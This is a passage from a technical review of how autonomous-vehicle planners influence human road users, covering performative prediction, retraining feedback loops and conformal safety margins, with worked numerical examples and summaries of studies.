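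Acting unpredictably is a poor choice when the vehicle benefits from people understanding it. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated leader-follower games in which people have to infer the leader's strategy from its past actions. If a vehicle yields at random 70% of the time, a person would need roughly 80 encounters to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. A simpler strategy can work better if people learn it sooner, even if it would work slightly worse with people who already knew the vehicle's strategy.

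*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, models the learning directly. In its model, the driver has a hidden strategy that changes in response to the vehicle's actions. The planner estimates both the strategy and how it is changing, and accounts for how an action now will affect later encounters. In a study with 20 people driving a simulated car, this planner maintained the vehicle's influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 encounters.

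#### Modelling what people expect the robot to do

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) models how a person's expectations change. Its predictor assumes that a person walking near a robot has beliefs about each one's top speed and how much distance each tries to keep. It finds a Nash equilibrium based on those beliefs to forecast the person's path and the path the person expects the robot to take. When the actual movements differ from the forecast, the predictor adjusts the beliefs using a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements.

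In simulations where people became faster and kept less distance over eight rounds, AToM was the only one of five predictors whose errors fell from round to round. In a simulated doorway, a robot using an older predictor collided with the person in 7 of 15 rounds, while AToM correctly forecast when the person would go first. However, the researchers had programmed the simulated people to change in speed and distance, the same things AToM adjusts, so the test was easier than it would be with people who changed in other ways.

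Ten real people then met a robot at a doorway 20 times each, without any collisions. One person always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. A model in which everyone gradually becomes bolder would have been wrong about the second person. The study didn't test another predictor with the same people, so it can't show how much AToM helped. It also doesn't show whether people held the beliefs that the model assigned to them, since different beliefs could lead to the same path.

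In their lane-change study, Chung and colleagues simulated repeated encounters and found that cooperation increased regardless of the proportion of AVs. But the simulated vehicles changed their behavior only by copying others of the same type, and they were more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. The results depend on this rule and on the uncertain payoffs, whereas Sagheb and colleagues observed real people learning.

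### Is it manipulative to plan for people's reactions?

One objection to these planners is that they treat other drivers as something to control. A driver who brakes for a merging AV hasn't agreed to take part in its plan, and may not know the planner chose the manoeuvre to make them brake.

The usual reply is that every vehicle influences the people around it. A driver who signals and edges towards a gap is asking for room, and one who always waits also changes how others behave. Sagheb and colleagues argue that AVs could make people drive more aggressively, whether by being consistently defensive or by repeatedly cutting in. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that planning for people's reactions makes driving more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

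This is a good reply to the claim that an AV should have no influence at all, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. A useful test is whether the method would still work if people understood it. Edging towards a gap works better when others know what it means, but keeping people unsure whether a robot will avoid hitting them stops working once they know it always will. The second method depends on a false impression about safety, which is much harder to defend than an ordinary request for room.

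A planner that can identify considerate drivers can save time most easily by pushing in front of them. Considerate drivers would then wait more often than selfish ones, which would give people a reason to seem less considerate.

A vehicle that always gives way is easy to bully. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) studies this in an online game where two cars meet at a one-lane bridge. A cautious AV has to back off if a person drives onto the bridge, even when the AV has the right of way. The alternative is a planner that punishes people for how they behaved in earlier rounds. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. On a real road, the vehicle would have to recognise the same driver later, and punishing that driver with a delay could also hold up everyone behind them.

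The safety objection is strongest when the planner misjudges the driver. Braking in front of drivers to find out whether they are distracted puts the distracted ones at the most risk, because they are least able to react. A safer rule would let the vehicle edge into a gap only while it could still stop or return to its lane if the driver did nothing. However, drivers may learn that the vehicle always backs off, which would give them less reason to let it in.

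## What happens when the predictor is retrained on behaviour it helped to cause?

Developers usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining the predictor on new recordings and releasing the new version. But when the recordings come from the company's own AVs, as many of Waymo's now do, they show people responding to vehicles that used an earlier predictor. The new predictor changes how the vehicles drive, people respond differently, and the next recordings change again. This cycle may settle after a few releases or continue indefinitely.

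*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank forecasts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges more interest, which makes a default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it applies to statements such as "I apologize", which perform an act rather than describe it.

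### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution that depends on the model. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (unrelated to the angle that measured how considerate a driver is). $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data once model $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, or error score, of the model on one observation $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

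$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

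A developer can check that a model is stable by releasing it, recording what people do and seeing whether any other model fits those recordings better. Checking that it is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because the developer would need to know what people would do if each of the other models were used instead.

Retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one brought about:

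$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If the current model is stable, retraining returns the same model.

### Retraining a forecast of accepted gaps

Suppose a predictor has only one parameter, $t$, the gap in metres that it predicts drivers will accept when they cut in ahead of the AV. When $t$ is smaller, the planner brakes sooner for cars that edge over. Drivers learn that the AV makes room, so they accept less space. On average they accept $3.8+0.5t$ metres. The developer starts with $t=9.6$, learned from human traffic, and retrains the predictor after each release.

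| Release | Forecast gap | Average gap drivers then accept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 m | 8.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 | 8.6 m | 8.1 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 8.1 m | 7.85 m | 0.25 m |
| 4 | 7.85 m | 7.725 m | 0.125 m |

The forecasts approach 7.6 metres, the gap at which drivers do exactly what the predictor expects. The values 9.6 and 7.6 are close to the median cut-in gaps ahead of human drivers and the Waymo vehicle, but the drivers' response to the forecast is invented. There seems to be no published measurement of how much accepted gaps change when an AV's forecast changes.

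The result depends on the slope of the response, which is 0.5 here. All four responses below have the same stable forecast of 7.6 metres.

| Slope | Average gap drivers accept | Successive forecasts (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.8+0.5t$ | 9.6, 8.6, 8.1, 7.85 | Approaches 7.6 |
| −0.5 | $11.4-0.5t$ | 9.6, 6.6, 8.1, 7.35 | Approaches 7.6 from alternating sides |
| 1.2 | $1.2t-1.52$ | 9.6, 10.0, 10.48, 11.06 | Moves further and further away |
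| −1.2 | $16.72-1.2t$ | 9.6, 5.2, 10.48, 4.14 | Swings more and more widely |

With a slope of 1.2, a forecast that started slightly below 7.6 would shrink with each release instead. Real gaps can't grow or shrink forever, so the forecasts would eventually reach some physical limit.

A negative slope is also plausible. If the planner responds to a forecast of short gaps by leaving more room in advance, drivers have longer openings to choose from and the recorded gaps get longer. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a loop self-fulfilling if a forecast makes its own outcome more common, and self-negating if it makes that outcome rarer. Which kind of loop the gap forecast creates could therefore depend on the planner.

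### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model. The earth mover's distance measures the change in the data as the smallest average distance the observations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the gap example, a forecast 1 metre longer makes every driver accept a gap about half a metre longer, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5.

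The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If $\gamma$ is small, the loss is nearly flat there, and a small change in the data can move the best model a long way. With squared error, $(z-t)^2$, both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ equal 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$.

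Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.5, the forecast gets within 10 centimetres of 7.6 metres after five rounds. With a slope of 0.9, it would take 29 rounds.

The guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, and retraining jumps between two extremes forever, even if people barely respond to the model. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the limit that applies with unlimited data, and the number of observations required grows exponentially with the number of variables in each one, which is very large for a traffic scene. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the predictors in AVs, because they are neural networks, whose loss is not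 convex in their parameters.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) relax some of these conditions in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They report that when people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute, but show that a random mixture of models can still be stable, however people respond. To build this mixture, the developer uses a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, keeps every version it produces and picks one at random each time. No single model would then do noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces.

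### A more accurate model can be a worse one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model is not always the most accurate. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the chance it produces. But a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable and this outweighs the bias.

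The same thing can happen with accepted gaps. Suppose that drivers who accept shorter gaps also vary less, so that the variance of the gaps is $1+0.4t$. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

$$(1+0.4t)+(3.8+0.5t-t)^2$$

| Forecast | Average gap accepted | Variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m (stable) | 7.6 m | 4.04 | 0 | 4.04 |
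| 6.8 m (optimal) | 7.2 m | 3.72 | 0.16 | 3.88 |

The optimal predictor always forecasts 40 centimetres too little, but it makes drivers easier to predict. It also makes them cut in 40 centimetres closer on average than the stable predictor does, which the error score does not penalise.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be, but the limit can be loose. If forecasts never miss by more than 5 metres, it guarantees only that the two models' forecasts are within 5 metres of each other, when they are actually 0.8 metres apart.

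*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that plain retraining can settle on a suboptimal model even when the data shift in simple ways, and that regularisation, an added penalty on the model's parameters, can correct this. In the gap example, a penalty of about $0.059\,t^2$ would correct the stable forecast from 7.6 to 6.8 metres, but it would also bring cars closer together. To choose that penalty, the developer would need to know how both the average gap and its variance respond to the forecast.

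A stronger version of the problem can arise with pedestrians. On the invented street, the vehicle brakes if the forecast chance of crossing is above 50%, and 90% of pedestrians then cross. Suppose that when the vehicle holds its speed, only 2% step out because they are frightened. Forecasts of 90% and 2% would both be correct, but their expected squared errors would be 0.09 and about 0.02. A developer who chose the predictor with the lowest error in live driving would pick the one that forecasts 2%, which keeps pedestrians on the kerb by making the vehicle drive at them.

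This makes live accuracy risky as a training goal, even though it is a better guide to driving than accuracy on recordings. A developer could create the same pressure unintentionally by repeatedly releasing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. Fybish and Susnjak describe a tension between forecasting accurately and steering people towards a particular outcome. They also discuss "performative power", a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour, and note that a firm may use this power for its own profit. A robotaxi company benefits directly if pedestrians wait. It would have to score delays and close encounters for other people separately from forecasting error to avoid rewarding intimidation.

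### The planner comes between the forecast and the driver

Unlike borrowers, who may know their credit score, road users don't see an AV's forecast. They respond to how the vehicle moves, which the planner decides. The slope in the gap example is therefore the product of two other slopes. Suppose the planner starts braking 0.2 seconds sooner for each metre by which the forecast gap shrinks, and drivers accept a gap 2.5 metres shorter for each second of earlier braking. The overall slope is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. If an update doubles the planner's response to 0.4 seconds per metre, the slope rises to 1 and retraining no longer settles, even though drivers respond to braking as they did before.

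The developer can therefore make the loop more stable by using a planner that reacts less sharply to small changes in the forecast. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ also describes the predictor combined with one particular planner, so changing the planner changes $\mathcal{D}$. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the theory to the whole policy instead, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable policy. One of its motivating examples is AVs that change how pedestrians and other cars behave.

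Planners also make yes-or-no choices, such as whether to brake, so a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in behaviour. This breaks the condition on $\varepsilon$. In the original version of the invented street, 10% of pedestrians cross if the vehicle holds its speed. A predictor that starts at 34% doesn't make the vehicle brake, and retraining moves its forecast to 10%, where it stays. A predictor that starts at 80% makes the vehicle brake, and retraining moves its forecast to 90%, where it stays. The first version therefore determines whether the vehicle ends up always braking or never braking. The developer couldn't discover the other outcome from the error score or by retraining further, because both final models are stable and equally accurate.

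If a forecast is self-negating, there may be no stable model. Suppose the planner closes the gap ahead whenever the forecast chance of a cut-in is above 50%. Drivers cut in 10% of the time if the gap closes and 90% of the time if it stays open. A forecast of 90% closes the gap, so only 10% cut in. Retraining changes the forecast to 10%, so the gap stays open and 90% cut in. With further retraining, the forecast alternates between 90% and 10% forever, much as in an example by Perdomo and colleagues.

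If the developer retrains on all the data collected so far, and not just the latest batch, the forecasts move towards 50% and hover around it. In its review of related work, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that accumulated real data can stabilise such loops. The mixture of releases is nearly stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, because no single forecast would do much better on the combined data. But each release forecasts about 50% when the true figure is 10% or 90%, an error of about 40 percentage points.

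A predictor that takes the vehicle's action as an input could forecast 10% if the gap closes and 90% if it stays open. Both forecasts would stay correct after any number of releases, because the releases change how often the vehicle takes each action, not the response $r(y\mid h,a)$. A good interventional predictor therefore removes the part of the feedback loop caused by reactions within an encounter.

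It can't remove the part that comes from long-run adaptation, because that adaptation changes $r$ itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar distinction about the bank. The bank could forecast the chance of default separately for each interest rate, which might deal with the effect of the rate. But customers may also learn how the model works and change their finances to suit it, which the researchers describe as harder to fix.

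### Habits with a memory

In the basic theory, releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times, regardless of which models were released before. This assumption fits reactions within a single encounter, but a driver who has met hundreds of cautious AVs remembers them after the model is updated, so the new data can also depend on the old model.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add this memory. In their version, people's behaviour after each release depends on both the new model and how they behaved before. In one example, behaviour moves a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the way towards its eventual response each round:

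$$d_k=(1-\delta)\,d_{k-1}+\delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)$$

where $d_k$ is the distribution of behaviour after release $k$. Suppose the company retrains monthly, and drivers move a fifth of the way towards their eventual response each month. The first forecast is again 9.6 metres. If the company kept using it, drivers would eventually accept 8.6 metres, but after one month they still accept 9.4. The developer sees an error of 20 centimetres instead of a metre and may conclude that the AVs hardly affect anyone. The next two monthly averages are 9.22 and 9.06 metres, and it takes 29 months to get within 10 centimetres of 7.6.

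Slow adaptation can also make an unstable loop look stable. Brown and colleagues give an example in which a change of 1 in the model immediately changes behaviour by $\varepsilon$, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any change in behaviour carries over to the next round. If $\varepsilon=0.6$, the immediate response looks safe because the basic theory allows anything below 1. But if the new model stays in use, the effect builds up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 and so on, for a total of 1.5. Retraining every round makes each change in the model 1.2 times as large as the last, and convergence in this example requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. A short trial after a release could therefore wrongly suggest that retraining is safe.

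One remedy is to keep each model in use until behaviour settles before retraining. Brown and colleagues compared this with ordinary retraining in a simulation based on the financial records of 18,357 people. Three groups learned about each new credit model at different speeds, as commuters might learn about a robotaxi fleet sooner than visitors. Waiting required fewer rounds of retraining except when people responded very strongly, but ordinary retraining always settled in less total time. For an AV company, waiting would mean leaving a predictor on the road for months after finding it was wrong.

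Each release of driving software also needs safety testing, which the basic theory leaves out. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach stability in few releases, because deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate people's responses accurately can run the retraining loop many times without releasing anything. Today's traffic simulators could make this possible for some reactions within an encounter, but their simulated people don't change their habits.

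Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether people respond by a fixed rule, let alone measure how sensitive that rule is. They conclude that simple retraining is sensible on the condition that people don't respond too strongly to the model or to the past. Nobody yet knows whether drivers and pedestrians around AVs meet that condition.

### Several fleets and one population

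In a city with several robotaxi companies, drivers' habits depend on all the fleets they meet. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to learners that share a population. In one example, several mapping apps forecast travel times. Drivers choose routes based on the forecasts, so each app's forecasts affect the travel times that the others predict.

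Suppose drivers don't distinguish between fleets, and each company's forecast has a slope of 0.4. With two companies, the average accepted gap is $1.52+0.4t_1+0.4t_2$. If both start at 9.6 metres and retrain together, their forecasts fall to 9.2, then 8.88, and approach 7.6. A third company with the same influence brings the combined slope to 1.2. If all three retrain together, their forecasts move away from any stable value, as in the third row of the earlier table.

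Each company could change its own forecast while the others stayed the same, measure a slope of 0.4 and conclude that its retraining was safe. Narang and colleagues' condition for convergence applies to all the learners jointly:

$$\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2<1$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much company $i$'s data change when any of the companies' models change. In the example, the sum is 0.64 for two companies and 1.44 for three. The danger arises only if the third fleet adds to AVs' total influence. If it only took passengers from the others, and drivers met no more AVs than before, each company's slope might fall and the total could stay the same.

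When all the fleets are stable, each company's model is the best fit to its data, but a company might still do better by accounting for how its model changes people's behaviour. If every company did this, they might reach a Nash equilibrium, but Narang and colleagues found that such an equilibrium is much harder to compute and requires stricter conditions. Their analysis also assumes that the companies know each other's models, which AV companies don't publish. Simple retraining doesn't need this knowledge if each company's error depends only on its own model and data.

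Driving also changes for other reasons, such as roadworks and fuel prices. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share $\alpha$ of the data come from sources the model doesn't affect. This multiplies the effective slope by $1-\alpha$. If 80% of drivers ignore the AVs and the rest respond with a slope of 3, the overall slope is 0.6 and retraining settles. It would stop settling once more than a third of drivers responded. A company's experience with a small fleet may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the fleet grows.

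The unaffected drivers can also change their behaviour, which moves the stable model. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining on recent data keeps up with these outside changes if they are slow, but can do badly if they are fast and unpredictable. To one company, a rival's software update would look like such a change.

This literature often uses traffic as an illustration, but it is hard to find work that tests the theory with data on how people behave around AVs. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants, and Narang and colleagues' most realistic experiment used data from ride-hailing platforms. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a routing app as an example and gives limits on the model's error that depend on the share of drivers who changed route because of a forecast. According to the paper, a routing company can observe that share. An AV company would find the equivalent harder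 to observe, because it can't see what gap a driver would have accepted if the vehicle had used a different predictor.

### Can a company measure the effect of its own forecasts?

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when a company can use old recordings to predict how people will respond to a new predictor before releasing it. The recordings must at least include the forecasts in use at the time. The paper notes that public benchmark datasets rarely include these.

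Data recorded under the old predictor may not show how drivers would respond to a new one, because the old predictor always gave the same forecast in the same situation. Suppose that on every road, the average gap drivers accept equals the gap the old predictor forecast. The predictor may be accurate and have no effect on drivers, drivers may accept whatever gap it forecasts, or they may accept a gap halfway between the forecast and what they would have accepted without its influence. All three explanations fit the recordings, but they imply different behaviour under a new predictor. If the new predictor forecasts 12 metres on a road where the old one forecast 8, drivers would accept 8 metres under the first explanation, 12 under the second and 10 under the third.

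Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census records with a simulated response to forecasts added. When the old predictor was a fixed formula of the same simple kind as the true relationship, a model given that predictor's forecasts as an input learned to rely on them alone. When the predictor was replaced, this model did worse than one that ignored the forecasts.

They identify three features that can make the effect measurable, one of which is randomness in the forecasts. In their simulations, even a small amount was enough. Randomness in the decision can also work if people respond only to the decision and the data record everything else that matters. This suits an AV because it could randomly vary when it brakes without making its forecasts less accurate.

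If the planner brakes whenever the forecast chance of crossing is above 50%, the company can also compare pedestrians with forecasts of 49% and 51%. Their situations are nearly identical, but the vehicle brakes only for the second group, so a sudden difference in how many people cross is probably due to the braking. The result applies only near the 50% threshold. Extending it to a pedestrian with a forecast of 5% would require assuming that braking has the same effect on everyone. Real planners weigh many things at once, so they may not have such a clean threshold.

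The third possibility is that the forecasts still depend only on the situation but follow a more complicated pattern than the situation's direct effect on people's behaviour could produce. If the same pattern shows up in people's behaviour, it must come from the forecasts. This inference assumes that the forecast's effect is simply added to the situation's, but in traffic the effect of braking depends heavily on speed and distance.

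Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing the model in small steps, because the estimates become less reliable the further a new predictor is from the old one. There is a similar reason to make gradual changes when using methods that recalculate a safety margin after each release. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether forecasts affect outcomes at all, which would be a sensible check before a company estimates the size of the effect.

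All of these methods work best if a forecast about one person affects only that person. On a road, braking for one pedestrian also affects the driver behind and everyone else waiting at the kerb. The effect on habits is wider, because people learn from the whole fleet's behaviour and from what others tell them. If a company randomly varies its braking from one encounter to the next, it can measure how people react in the moment, but everyone will form habits around the same mixture of early and late braking. To measure long-run adaptation, it would have to run different versions in different cities for months, and people in one city could still see videos of the cars in another.

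## Can a safety margin be guaranteed when people respond to it?

A planner can allow for wrong forecasts by keeping the vehicle a safety margin away from each forecast path. Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to set that margin. It works with any predictor and any distribution of errors, and it guarantees that a chosen share of people, such as 90%, will stay within the margin. But the guarantee assumes that people behave as they did when the developer collected the errors, and a new margin can change how they behave.

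### Choosing a margin from 99 errors

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses recordings that the predictor didn't train on. For each one, the developer finds the largest distance between the forecast path and the person's actual path. The developer then sorts these $n$ errors from smallest to largest. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of people, the margin has to be the $k$-th smallest error, where

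$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a target of 90% coverage, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the planner stays at least 1.2 metres, plus any clearance it needs anyway, from each position in the next pedestrian's forecast.

This works if the errors are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old one. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable. A poor predictor also reaches 90%, but with a wider margin.

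The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 errors. With any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of person. If one pedestrian in ten is a child who runs, a margin that covers everyone except these children still has 90% coverage.

### Why a new margin makes the old errors out of date

Suppose the vehicle kept a margin of 3 metres while the developer collected the 99 errors. The planner then switches to 1.2 metres, so the vehicle drives closer to people. The same 99 pedestrians now hesitate longer at the kerb or step back when the predictor expected them to walk on. Only 80 of them stay within 1.2 metres of their forecasts, and the 90th smallest error rises to 1.56 metres.

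Widening a margin can also increase prediction errors. If the vehicle starts keeping more distance from people, they may walk closer to it or cut across its path when the predictor had predicted they would wait.

In both cases, the old errors come from encounters with a different policy, so they aren't exchangeable with the new ones. The developer can collect new errors, but these lead to another margin, which changes the vehicle's path again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The planner needs the margin to choose a path, but the right margin depends on how people respond to that path.

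### Simulating people's responses to each plan

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by simulating people's responses before the robot moves. The robot first plans a path with no margin, then simulates several times how the crowd would react to a robot following that path. It measures its predictor's errors in these simulations, uses them to calculate a margin for each future time step, and plans again. It repeats these steps until the plan stops changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. A penalty for departing from the previous plan helps keep the margins from swinging back and forth between rounds.

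The method sets no limit on how strongly people may respond, but its guarantee holds only if the process converges, meaning that the last plan produces the same behaviour as the one before. With $N$ people and $T$ time steps, the chance that the robot avoids everyone is then at least $1-\alpha NT$. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and forecast 5 steps, so with ten people this lower bound is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee 90% for ten people, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.002, and the robot would need at least 499 recorded prediction errors for each time step.

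Each method guided the robot through 100 simulated scenes with ten people. People stayed within the margins for the whole 1.25-second forecast 93% of the time with the interaction-aware method, and 85% of the time with margins calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. Both figures exceed the 75% that the theory guarantees for one person. But better coverage didn't lead to fewer failures. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of scenes with the interaction-aware method and 99% with the precalibrated margins.

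One round of simulation worked about as well as ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using the same formula, ORCA, to model people in both the robot's simulations and the test. No humans took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well the margins hold when real people respond differently from the simulated ones.

### Widening the margin to allow for people's responses

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far people's paths can shift when the vehicle's plan changes. The vehicle starts with a margin $r$ that is wide enough to be safe, drives many encounters and calculates the high quantile $q$ of the errors, such as the 90th smallest of 99. The next margin must satisfy

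$$r_{\text{new}}\;\ge\; q+\beta\times(\text{change in plan})$$

The change in plan is the largest change in the vehicle's controls at any moment, and $\beta$ is the most that a person's path can shift for each unit of that change. The new plan depends on the new margin, so the planner can search for the smallest margin that satisfies the inequality.

There is also a shortcut. Let $\kappa$ be the most that people's paths can shift, in metres, when the margin changes by 1 metre. If $\kappa$ is less than 1, a safe choice is

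$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}\ \text{ if } q\le r,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa}\ \text{ if } q>r$$

In the example, the margin needed for 90% coverage grows by 0.2 metres for each metre that the vehicle's margin shrinks. The developer doesn't know this rate and assumes a cautious $\kappa$ of 0.3. The table leaves out random variation in the errors.

| Round | Without allowance: margin used | Margin needed | With allowance: margin used | Margin needed |
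|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 m | 1.20 m | 3.00 m | 1.20 m |
| 1 | 1.20 m | 1.56 m | 1.62 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 | 1.56 m | 1.49 m | 1.51 m | 1.50 m |
| 3 | 1.49 m | 1.50 m | 1.50 m | 1.50 m |

Both methods approach 1.5 metres, but without the allowance the margin is too narrow in rounds 1 and 3.

If $\beta$ is a true limit and the planner can find a path that respects the new margin, coverage meets the target in every round. But each round has a small chance of failure because the calibration data may be unrepresentative. The researchers set this chance at 5%, which could add up to 100% over 20 rounds. To have 95% confidence in all 20 rounds together, a developer would need 99.75% in each. The theory guarantees a settled margin only if $\kappa$ is below 1/3.

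The researchers tested the method in a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who veers away more strongly as the car gets closer. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored the car. The car updated its margin after each round of 1,000 runs. The margin settled near 0.78 in the simulation's distance units, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering. Methods that kept using errors from the first round, or from runs in which the pedestrian ignored the car, ended with margins near 0.54 and almost no coverage.

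These are failures of the margin, not collisions. The simulated pedestrians always respond by moving away from the car, so many who left the margin were probably moving out of danger.

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds. But the drone avoided collisions in every run with all four methods, even those without the allowance, because the other drones had learned to keep clear. The researchers also set $\kappa$ to 0.6, so their theory doesn't guarantee that the margin would settle as it did. Neither experiment involved humans.

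The theory treats the plan as a fixed sequence of actions for the whole encounter, but an AV replans many times a second. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers that keep correcting the vehicle's motion. It calculates a "distribution shift budget" from how sensitive the vehicle and its surroundings are to a policy change.

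### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call the problem "endogenous distribution shift" and adapt the theory of performative prediction to it. Their vehicle starts with no margin, drives a batch of encounters and calculates the quantile $\hat q$ of the errors. It then moves its margin $q$ only part of the way towards this value:

$$q_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,q+\gamma\,\hat q$$

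where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the margin hardly changes. The smoothing can calm margins that overshoot in alternate directions, but can't stop margins that keep growing because each increase calls for an even larger one.

The process converges if $L_{\text{MPC}}\times L_{\text{CP}}<1$. The first factor limits how far the distribution of everyone's paths can move when the margin changes by 1 metre, and the second limits how far the quantile can move when that distribution moves. The method guarantees coverage only once behaviour has settled.

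Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be much larger when people make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 90.5% of pedestrians wait as forecast, with errors near zero, and 9.5% cross, with errors of 7 metres. The margin for 90% coverage is near zero. If another 1% of pedestrians cross, people's paths shift by only 7 centimetres on average, but the margin rises to 7 metres, so $L_{\text{CP}}$ is about 100.

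The researchers tested the method on simulated vehicles. In the two-vehicle experiment, which used 200 test runs, only the ego vehicle used a margin, and the table shows the basic method. All the vehicles used a margin in the three-vehicle experiment, for which the table shows a version that also retrained the predictor each round.

| Round | Two vehicles: positions outside the margin (target 15%) | Collisions | Three vehicles: positions outside the margin (target 10%) | Collisions |
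|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

With two vehicles, the first margin was so wide that the ego vehicle failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds in 8% of runs. The round 2 margin was too narrow, and the vehicles collided in 6.5% of runs. By round 4 the ego vehicle succeeded in 96.5% of runs, compared with 90.5% when the researchers calibrated only once. However, on a road the collisions in round 2 would have involved people.

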